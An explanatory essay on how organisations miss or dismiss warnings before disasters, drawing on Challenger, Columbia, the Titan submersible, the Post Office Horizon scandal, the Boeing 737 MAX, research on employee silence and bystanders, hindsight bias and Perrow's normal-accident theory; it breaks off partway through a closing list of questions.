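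All four cold flights came after NASA raised the leak-test pressure on these joints, which might explain some of the difference. But among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, the commission's figures show damage on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature did not matter, the chance of that split would still be only about 1 in 90. These odds somewhat overstate how clear the pattern would have been beforehand, because the commission already knew what to look for.

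The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

### Whether managers knowingly took the risk

A harsher reading is that managers understood the danger and launched anyway. The commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission believed that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan rejects what Psych Safety, a website that summarises the book, calls a story of "amoral calculation", and argues that nobody broke a rule or knowingly gambled with lives.

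Part of the disagreement is about what the managers knew. They knew there was some risk, because their own documents listed the loss of the shuttle as a possible result of a leak and recorded the decision to "accept risk". It's much less likely that they thought a leak was probable. Losing a shuttle would set the programme back far more than waiting until April, so launching made sense only to someone who thought the danger was small. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol also counts against the idea that NASA's managers were determined to launch whatever the engineers said.

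However, people under pressure can persuade themselves that a risk is small. Lund changed his mind after an important customer objected. Mason said it had become clearer in the private discussion that an O-ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but the test behind this claim was little evidence of how cold rubber would behave. Vaughan accepts that NASA was under pressure and argues that the pressure worked by shaping what people thought was normal. The documents cannot easily show which account is right, since managers would have written down respectable reasons either way.

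NASA required its projects to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the commission found that Marshall had not reported this one, so the claim that nobody broke a rule goes too far. But Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters in detail about the O-rings in August 1985, which is hard to reconcile with a simple cover-up. The commission thought the briefing should have led headquarters to require a fix before the next flight.

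### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight and that foam had come off on most of them, although the design requirements did not allow it. NASA had come to treat the damage largely as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster. Managers did not class this as an in-flight anomaly, and shuttles flew again in November and January.

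Engineers saw Columbia's foam strike on film the day after launch but could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing. According to a case study by NASA (2011), Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch images, asked the manager Wayne Hale about using the military's highly classified equipment to photograph the wing in orbit. Mission managers dropped the idea after they could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

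The engineers were in much the same position as Thiokol's had been. They had to show that the wing was in danger before they could get the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described this as another reversal of the usual demand for proof of safety.

NASA's past experience was also a poor guide to this strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified seven foam losses from this part of the tank, including Columbia's, in the 72 missions with usable images. NASA had not known about all of them. Nobody had seen such a large piece hit so late in the climb.

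The board concluded that NASA's decisions about foam had followed the same course as its decisions about O-rings. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this comparison, so the judgement that the two cases show the same process is partly her own and isn't fully independent support for her theory. The foam losses and the failed requests for pictures are facts that don't depend on her interpretation.

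### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard. Deep-diving hulls are usually steel or titanium, but Titan's was mostly carbon fibre. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) found that OceanGate did not know how many deep dives the hull could survive.

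OceanGate tried to manage this risk with two monitoring systems. One measured strain (how much the hull deformed under pressure) so that staff could look for changes after each dive. The other monitored the hull for sounds of damage and was supposed to give the pilot time to surface, but the company had never shown that the sounds would come early enough.

In July 2022, as the submersible Titan neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive, people inside heard a loud bang. The BBC reported that OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, said the vessel had shifted in its frame. But the monitoring system's strain readings changed after that dive, and investigators later concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had separated.

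The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how an OceanGate contractor told a director that passengers had said the noise worried them, and raised other concerns. The director replied that the contractor lacked an "explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent the contractor home early. The Coast Guard found that such treatment discouraged others from speaking up.

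Investigators disagree about what OceanGate made of the strain data. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, calls the company's analysis flawed. gCaptain, a shipping news site, quotes the NTSB's conclusion that OceanGate therefore didn't know it needed to retire the hull after dive 80. The Coast Guard is harsher, saying that a lack of outside oversight and experienced staff let Rush ignore the data completely. Both could be partly right, since a company that doesn't look closely at its data may well not understand them.

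OceanGate also had strong reasons to keep diving. Some customers had paid years in advance, and by 2023 the company was asking employees to go without pay temporarily. Bad weather and breakdowns had spoiled every dive that season. One passenger remembered Rush saying, "I'm going to get a dive in, even if it kills me." Rasmussen's model describes the same kinds of pressure, but OceanGate's were unusually severe.

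Titan's safety record sounded better than it was. OceanGate's count of dives included 49 made with an earlier hull, which the company had scrapped after finding damage. The Coast Guard found that Titan never left its launch platform in 2023 before its last dive, and that the three dives before the fatal one reached only about ten metres. Those dives gave no evidence that the hull could withstand the pressure at the Titanic, though Popular Science's *OceanGate’s ‘Titan’ went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion* makes the later record sound like repeated survival in a damaged craft.

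Vaughan's account fits Titan less well than Rasmussen's does. NASA's engineers formally reviewed the damage to their seals, whereas OceanGate skipped most of that process. Six days before the implosion, waves slammed Titan repeatedly against its platform, and the Coast Guard found no record that anyone inspected it afterwards. Rush had boasted in 2021 of breaking rules. This was open disregard for ordinary safety practice, but Rush piloted the last dive himself, so he presumably did not expect the hull to fail.

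### The problem of studying only disasters

Anyone who studies only disasters will find plenty of accepted anomalies, because complex systems always have some. Before Challenger's last launch, O-rings had shown damage or signs of heat on 14 of 24 flights, and all 14 returned safely. NASA then flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and most of them lost foam.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 engineering projects accept recurring anomalies and nine of those have accidents, while the other 100 fix every anomaly and one has an accident. Investigators who studied only the accidents would find accepted anomalies in 90% of them, yet the accident rate in both groups is 1%. Researchers would need to compare the two rates to show that acceptance is dangerous. Managers made a similar mistake the night before Challenger's launch, when they looked only at flights with damage and left out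 the undamaged flights that would have revealed the effect of temperature.

A short run of safe flights is still weak evidence that the risk is low. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Seven flights had returned with damage to the joints between booster sections. If each had faced a one-in-six chance of disaster, the chance of all seven surviving would still have been about 28%. NASA would have needed about 300 flights with that kind of damage and no accident to be 95% confident, from the flight record alone, that the risk per flight was below 1%.

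Case studies of disasters are good evidence of how people come to accept damage, but they don't reliably show how often this ends badly. A fairer test would be to follow all the anomalies that NASA accepted, including the many that never got worse, and check whether the dangerous ones looked different at the time.

One possible way to tell dangerous anomalies from acceptable ones is to check whether the damage exceeded the limits that engineers had predicted. NASA could not have flown the shuttle if it had grounded the fleet for every anomaly. But its engineers had set a maximum of 0.090 inches for O-ring erosion, and in June 1985 they took apart a joint from an April flight and measured 0.171 inches. If they had agreed beforehand to stop flying whenever damage exceeded the prediction, they would have grounded the shuttle seven months before the Challenger accident. Such a rule would also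 cause some needless delays, and two shuttle accidents are too few to estimate how many.

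## The view that people who notice faults are silenced or disbelieved

A rule that stops flights when damage exceeds a prediction works only if the people who measure the damage report it and someone believes them. Some researchers think organisations lose many warnings at this point. They think somebody usually knows about the fault, but the information doesn't reach anyone who could act, as happened with the Thiokol engineers' objections before Challenger's launch.

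Some concerns are lost at each level of management, and the losses compound, as they did along the chain of steps at the water works. If each of four managers passes on 70% of the concerns they hear, only 24% reach the top. This can happen without any of the four thinking they are hiding anything.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People dislike passing on bad news even when they have nothing to fear. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, describes an experiment in which students learned that a fellow participant had good or bad news waiting. The students had not caused the bad news, and the recipient had no power over them. They readily passed on good news but were much more likely to leave out the substance when the news was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

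People who notice faults may have good reason to be cautious about reporting them. In 11 experiments for *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) found that people tend to dislike whoever brings them bad news, even when that person plainly had nothing to do with it.

Employee silence means withholding a concern about work from people who could act on it. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken argue that managers encourage silence when they fear criticism and believe that management knows best, that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy. Employees then come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken cite interviews by Ryan and Oestreich with 260 employees of 22 American organisations, in which more than 70% said they were afraid to speak up about problems at work.

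Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer (30%), followed by fear of damaging a relationship (27.5%). A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared punishment.

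These reasons need different remedies. Suppose speaking up has a chance *p* of getting a fault fixed, and the employee values the fix at *b* but would lose goodwill or career prospects worth *c* by speaking up. Speaking up is worthwhile only if *pb* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a tenth of *b*, the employee needs to believe the chance of success is more than 10%. A law against retaliation that halves *c* would lower that threshold to 5%, but an employee who puts the chance at 2% will still say nothing.

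Employees may also hold back without having had a bad experience. Detert and Edmondson (2011) began the research for *Implicit Voice Theories* by interviewing 190 people at a large technology company. They identified five rules that people take for granted:

- A suggestion for change will offend a boss who feels attached to the current way of working.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
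- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

In later studies, people who believed these rules more strongly reported staying silent more often, and their current bosses' behavior did not fully explain this. A new manager who welcomes criticism may therefore not hear any for a long time. The rule about solid data is especially harmful to early warnings. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to Challenger, and the ward staff who worried about a patient with a normal score had the same difficulty.

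### Assuming that someone else has reported it

A fault that everyone knows about may go unreported because each person assumes a colleague has dealt with it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

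This large effect on each listener does not necessarily make the victim much less safe. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, at least one would act about 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), nearly as often as a single listener would when alone.

Latané and Darley's other experiment is more worrying for a control room. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they fed smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as those who were alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups. Unlike the intercom listeners, these students could see one another, and each took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless.

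People are more likely to act when the danger is obvious. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine in ten of them, and this was more likely when more people were present. A slightly odd reading on a shared screen is probably more like the smoke than a street fight. Everyone in a meeting may privately doubt the reading but be reassured by the others' silence.

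### Rewards for finishing on time

A manager can also lose pay by reporting a fault. Suppose a project manager will receive a £10,000 bonus for finishing by June, and reporting a fault would delay the project until September. If the fault has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs the company £5 million, reporting it saves the company £100,000 on average. But the manager would certainly lose the bonus, and may have changed jobs before any accident happens.

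Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*. The managers slanted their reports 60% of the time and were twice as likely to make a project sound better than it was as to make it sound worse, so about 40% of reports were too rosy and 20% too gloomy. A senior manager who corrects for this by assuming that every project is slightly worse than it sounds will misjudge the projects with gloomy reports even more. The survey did not isolate the effect of bonuses or deadlines, so there is less direct evidence for this explanation than for the others.

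### False shortfalls at the Post Office

In the British Post Office scandal, people complained loudly for years and nobody with authority believed them. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office replaced paper accounts in its branches with Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt.

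Some of the shortfalls that Horizon reported were of money that had never existed. *Bates v Post Office*, a High Court judgment of December 2019, describes a bug discovered in Dalmellington, Scotland. A worker there tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond properly, the worker pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. Its records now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found 112 cases of this bug at 88 branches over five years, most of which staff corrected.

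A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall still had to declare, at the end of each accounting period, that the books balanced before the branch could keep trading. People who could not afford to make up the difference sometimes signed figures they knew to be wrong, and the Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Lee Castleton, in Yorkshire, called for help 91 times. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000, won in 2007 and was awarded £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

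Many sub-postmasters said the helpline told them that nobody else was having such problems. A sub-postmaster who believed this had good reason to doubt themselves, because a single unexplained shortfall could be due to a typing mistake, a dishonest assistant or a bug. Similar shortfalls at many unconnected branches would point to the software, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see them all.

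### What the engineers knew

Fujitsu's engineers had much of the missing evidence. In 2006 one of them, Anne Chambers, noted that a bug that had affected a branch in Falkirk had been around for years and hit a number of sites most weeks. In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed another bug, which had affected about 60 branches. Their notes listed the risks of publicity, including loss of confidence in Horizon and the effect on court cases in which branches were disputing its data.

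That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, of theft. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had testified about Horizon for the prosecution. In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to disclose them to the courts.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of the final report in July 2025. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew about the system's bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports a stronger finding, that a number of senior people at the Post Office were aware of the problem. That would mean they let prosecutions go ahead despite knowing of it, whereas officials who only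 should have known may have failed to ask.

A full answer must wait for the other five volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that he would publish them together but not for some months, partly because the law requires him to warn anyone he plans to criticise and consider their replies. He had not published them by the end of November. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, citing the BBC, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

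Employee silence explains only part of this case. Engineers recorded bugs in writing and discussed them with the customer, and sub-postmasters complained constantly. But the information did not reach defendants and judges, and the Post Office did not believe the people who complained. Encouraging staff to speak up would have done little for Castleton, who had already made 91 calls.

### The presumption that a computer works properly

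English law made the sub-postmasters' position harder. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using computer records as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze), the commission thought the section served "no useful purpose" and expected courts to treat computers like other mechanical instruments.

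Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the computer's records must prove that it was not. But defendants needed Fujitsu's fault records to raise that doubt, and they found it hard to get them without raising it first. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had been in a similar position.

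The presumption is also based on how often a computer is right overall, which can differ from how often it is right in disputed cases. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 14 sub-postmasters a year steal from their branches, a shortfall that ends up in court is about as likely to be false as real.

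It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Many defendants pleaded guilty, some to avoid a more serious charge, so no court tested the evidence against them. Section 69 might not have protected the rest either, because a Fujitsu engineer willing to vouch for Horizon at trial could have done so under the old rule too. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied largely on the Post Office's failure to disclose such evidence. The court also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as an actual loss.

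Sub-postmasters were also disbelieved before Horizon and before the law changed. June Tooby, a sub-postmaster in County Durham, used Capture, an earlier accounting program that was also probably faulty. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned on the issue, told the House of Lords that Tooby had explained to a judge why the computer was wrong and that the judge had dismissed her argument out of hand (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

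Reform has been slow. In 2022 a minister wrote that the government had no plans to review the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). A new government asked for evidence in January 2025 and proposed that any change cover records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

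In February 2026 peers debated an amendment to abolish the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Successive governments had objected that a change could cause long delays because nearly every prosecution now uses computer evidence. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence used so widely should not be above the law. The minister, Baroness Levitt, said the government was still studying responses to its call for evidence, which had closed ten months earlier.

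By 10 March the government was planning to change the rules of criminal procedure. One peer welcomed the plan but complained that it left the presumption in place, and Kidron called it a "quick fix". Requiring earlier disclosure of fault records could still help defendants a good deal, since their main difficulty was getting the evidence.

### Convictions, deaths and compensation

Estimates of the number of victims vary. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports more than 700 convictions of branch managers between 1999 and 2015 and about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. The lower figure probably covers only cases the Post Office brought itself, since other authorities also prosecuted people using Horizon data. City AM reports that all but 50 to 60 of the roughly 1,000 people prosecuted were convicted, and that 236 went to prison.

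Williams identified 13 suicides that may have resulted from the scandal. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. One of the dead was Martin Griffiths, whom the Post Office had falsely accused of stealing £100,000. The inquiry heard that the Post Office tried to keep the case quiet by paying his widow compensation in instalments and having her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

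In 2024 Parliament quashed convictions as a group by law instead of leaving each person to appeal. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) puts the number quashed at 611. By 31 January 2026, three compensation schemes had paid out about £1.44 billion, but 2,434 people had not been paid in full, and 1,528 of these had not had an offer. Fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days against a target of 30. Another 174 people had not answered official letters about their convictions, which a lawyer for the claimants put down to trauma and mistrust. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing.

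No one has yet faced charges over the prosecutions. Rowe reports that police are focusing on 15 suspects and had questioned 12 of them by the end of November 2026. The police had earlier hoped to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

### Concerns inside Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. In September 2020 the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, which draws on Boeing's internal documents.

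MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether this left the aircraft vulnerable if that sensor failed. Boeing kept the design, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing did not report this result to its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

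The FAA relied on Boeing employees to check much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had strong reasons to avoid changes. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

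In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and asked him to stop production. They later met, but the programme head did not stop it. Pierson was worried about how Boeing built the aircraft, but investigators blamed the crashes mainly on the design of MCAS and on what pilots had been told about it. The sensor that failed in Indonesia had come from an outside repair shop. Pierson's letter is good evidence that Boeing's managers resisted a serious warning, but not that they were warned about the fault that caused the crashes.

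In 2015 the engineer asked about the right fault, but colleagues had an answer. The simulator result showed that their answer might be wrong. Boeing had both parts of the warning, but the committee's evidence suggests that nobody with authority connected them.

### How much silence there really is

Researchers can't count the concerns that people never raise, so they usually ask people to recall them. In Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin's study, 85% of people said they had kept quiet about a concern at least once. If an employee has 50 important concerns over a career and a 4% chance of keeping quiet about each, the chance of keeping quiet at least once is 87% (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). The study's result is therefore compatible with employees raising nearly all their concerns.

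People's accounts of why they stayed silent may also be unreliable. They probably remember an unspoken worry better if it came true, and they may prefer to blame a frightening boss rather than admit that they weren't sure. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems, but their participants, such as students deciding whether to report smoke, aren't risking their careers by speaking up.

Documents written before an accident are better evidence, because hindsight cannot have changed them. Chambers's note and the Boeing engineer's question both show that somebody had seen a problem. But investigators look for such documents after a disaster and seldom publish the hundreds of similar messages that turned out to be mistaken.

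### Why managers dismiss complaints

Managers hear many complaints that are wrong. Some sub-postmasters made typing mistakes, and some branch staff stole. The Court of Appeal upheld three of the 42 convictions it considered in 2021 because those cases did not depend on Horizon. Ministers accepted that a law quashing convictions as a group might clear some guilty people.

Suppose a helpline receives 10,000 calls about unexplained shortfalls, and the software caused 5% of them. An adviser who always blames the caller will be right 95% of the time, but will leave 500 people with debts they don't owe. Blaming the caller looks sensible when each call is judged on its own, and it resembles how an operator ignores an alarm that is usually false.

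The Post Office could have checked for software faults without investigating every call. If the software caused 5% of all shortfalls and engineers had traced 100 randomly chosen ones to their source, the chance of finding no bugs would have been about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). Doubting any one complaint may be reasonable, but it does not justify telling a court that the system is sound when nobody has checked a fair sample of the complaints.

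## Could the warnings have been recognised at the time?

All five explanations assume that someone could have recognised a warning before the accident. Some researchers doubt that this is usually true. Investigators can search years of paperwork for any mention of the part that failed, but the people who worked there had the same paperwork without knowing which part would fail.

### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

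Japanese aircraft surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, distinguishes signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of evidence that pointed to something else or to nothing. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure beforehand, when it could mean several things.

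In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his research. The book described how people blamed the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that were buried in noise. Fischhoff set out to measure how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

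In an experiment by Fischhoff, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description, while four others also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as fact. For three of these four groups, the sentence was false. On average, students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who were not told the outcome and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered several events, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

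The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In one set of students, those who believed the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator reading a file after an accident may likewise notice a line that would have seemed minor beforehand.

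Fischhoff then told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The average gap shrank only to 9.2 points. When students had to guess how people who did not know the outcome had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. Members of an inquiry face much the same task when they judge what a reasonable operator should have seen.

In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A witness who sincerely remembers expecting trouble may therefore be wrong.

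FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 work and one successful one. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore what they knew. The effect is probably real, but Fischhoff's percentages are only a rough guide to its size.

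In Fischhoff's results, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it on average, and multiplied them by 3.5 at most. If the same held for accident inquiries, the average effect would make a danger that warranted a 20% estimate beforehand seem afterwards to have warranted 33%. The largest effect would raise a 2% estimate to about 7%. A bias of this size can make a doubtful warning look fairly convincing, but it cannot make a stray remark look like an obvious alarm. The bias may be larger in real inquiries, where people have died and investigators have spent months on one story.

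The experiments also gave every student the same few facts, whereas an inquiry chooses which documents to publish. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) cites research supporting the view that people could have avoided many accidents by heeding warnings, but it also notes that victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun". If lawyers can always find one, its existence is weak evidence that the danger stood out at the time.

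### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are impossible to foresee, however carefully people look. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) applies this idea to the reactor accident of 1979. He was concerned with systems that are both complex, so that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. In such a system, several small failures can combine into something the operators do not understand while it is happening. Perrow called this a normal accident because he thought such systems were bound to have one eventually, even if rarely.

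The number of possible fault combinations gives Perrow some support. Staff testified that Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves. Even 1,000 valves form 499,500 pairs, so nobody could rehearse every case of two valves in the wrong position, and the accident involved more than two faults.

Perrow accepted that there had been warnings. Relief valves like the one that stuck open had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once before at the same reactor. But he thought people in such industries received so many warnings that they had to ignore most of them. American nuclear plants sent their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and Perrow wrote that the commission had no reasonable system for analysing them. After an accident, he argued, investigators search "until they find what can pass for an unheeded warning".

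One engineer, spending an hour on each, could read all 2,000 reports in about a year. Deciding which ones mattered would be harder, but the number alone is a poor reason for not reading them.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, replied to Perrow in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), arguing that the accident was not “normal” in Perrow's sense and that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain it. Perrow had wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and Hopkins points out that a management explanation does this equally well. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins adds that the theory covers very few accidents and that its vague terms make it unclear which ones.

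Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and tight coupling make systems riskier but find Perrow too pessimistic. Engineers usually cannot predict every way an accident might happen, but they can often protect people without doing so. Ships carry lifeboats, for example, even though nobody has listed every possible cause of sinking. On this view, the people responsible for Three Mile Island only had to foresee the mistake that would do the damage, not the whole accident.

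### The memos about Davis-Besse

Some people foresaw the accident at Three Mile Island because a similar failure had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, the operators there cut back the emergency pumps, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. The core was unharmed because the Davis-Besse operators found the open relief valve in time and the reactor was running at only about 9% capacity.

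Joseph Kelly, an engineer, investigated for Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, and suggested warning every plant with similar equipment. On 9 February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter in a memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). Dunn wrote that if the reactor had been at full power with well-used fuel, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would have fallen below the top of the core, possibly damaging the fuel. He said the company had not given operators enough information, and proposed that they stop the emergency pumps only once certain flow, pressure and temperature readings had reached safe values. He called the matter very serious and asked for prompt correction.

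When the valve stuck at Three Mile Island more than 13 months later, the company had still not sent out new instructions. According to Perrow, some of its experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely, which could also cause damage. The training department said that operators already had instructions not to cut back the pumps during a leak, although the Davis-Besse crew had just done so. The question then went to a manager named Karrasch, who was on the copy list of Dunn's memo, and months passed without an answer. When a colleague asked Karrasch about it at a water cooler, he replied in passing that there was no problem. The colleague could not tell whether Karrasch meant there was no danger of overfilling the pressurizer or no danger to the core.

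In April 1978 the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also received a warning from outside the company. A report by Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, described how a rising pressurizer level might lead operators to cut back the pumps during a leak. Babcock & Wilcox replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

Perrow thought this history supported his theory. Karrasch told the presidential commission that the memo had simply been a low priority, and Perrow agreed that this was a mistake only in retrospect. That is hard to accept, because Dunn had called the matter very serious in writing more than a year before the accident. Perrow also argued that a warning would have helped the crew only if they had known what kind of accident they were in. But Dunn's rule did not require them to know this. The pressure at Three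 Mile Island was low, so under the rule they would have left the pumps running whatever they believed about the valve. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage if they had.

Hopkins's explanation therefore fits this accident better than Perrow's. No one foresaw the exact sequence of failures, but the manufacturer's engineers foresaw the crucial mistake and proposed a way to prevent it. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 incident, also defends the crew at Three Mile Island in his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

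Dunn's colleagues still had reasons to hesitate. Perrow reports that the new instructions sent out after the accident proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them, and that the revised version was closer to the old ones. Karrasch's office also had other urgent work, much of it due to new safety standards. His slowness would be easier to excuse if a dozen other memos that year were just as urgent and turned out to be wrong.

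Perrow later moved towards Hopkins's position. *Barry Turner*, an article about another sociologist who studied disasters, quotes a passage in which Perrow attributes the vast majority of disasters to organisational and social causes, and only a few to the structure of the system.

### Four questions that avoid hindsight

Dunn's memo is convincing because he wrote it before anyone knew how the story would end. Four questions can help to separate warnings like this from ones that only look clear afterwards:

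1. Did anything cross a limit that someone had already stated?
2. Did anyone report it at the time?
3. What did the people who dealt with the report believe?
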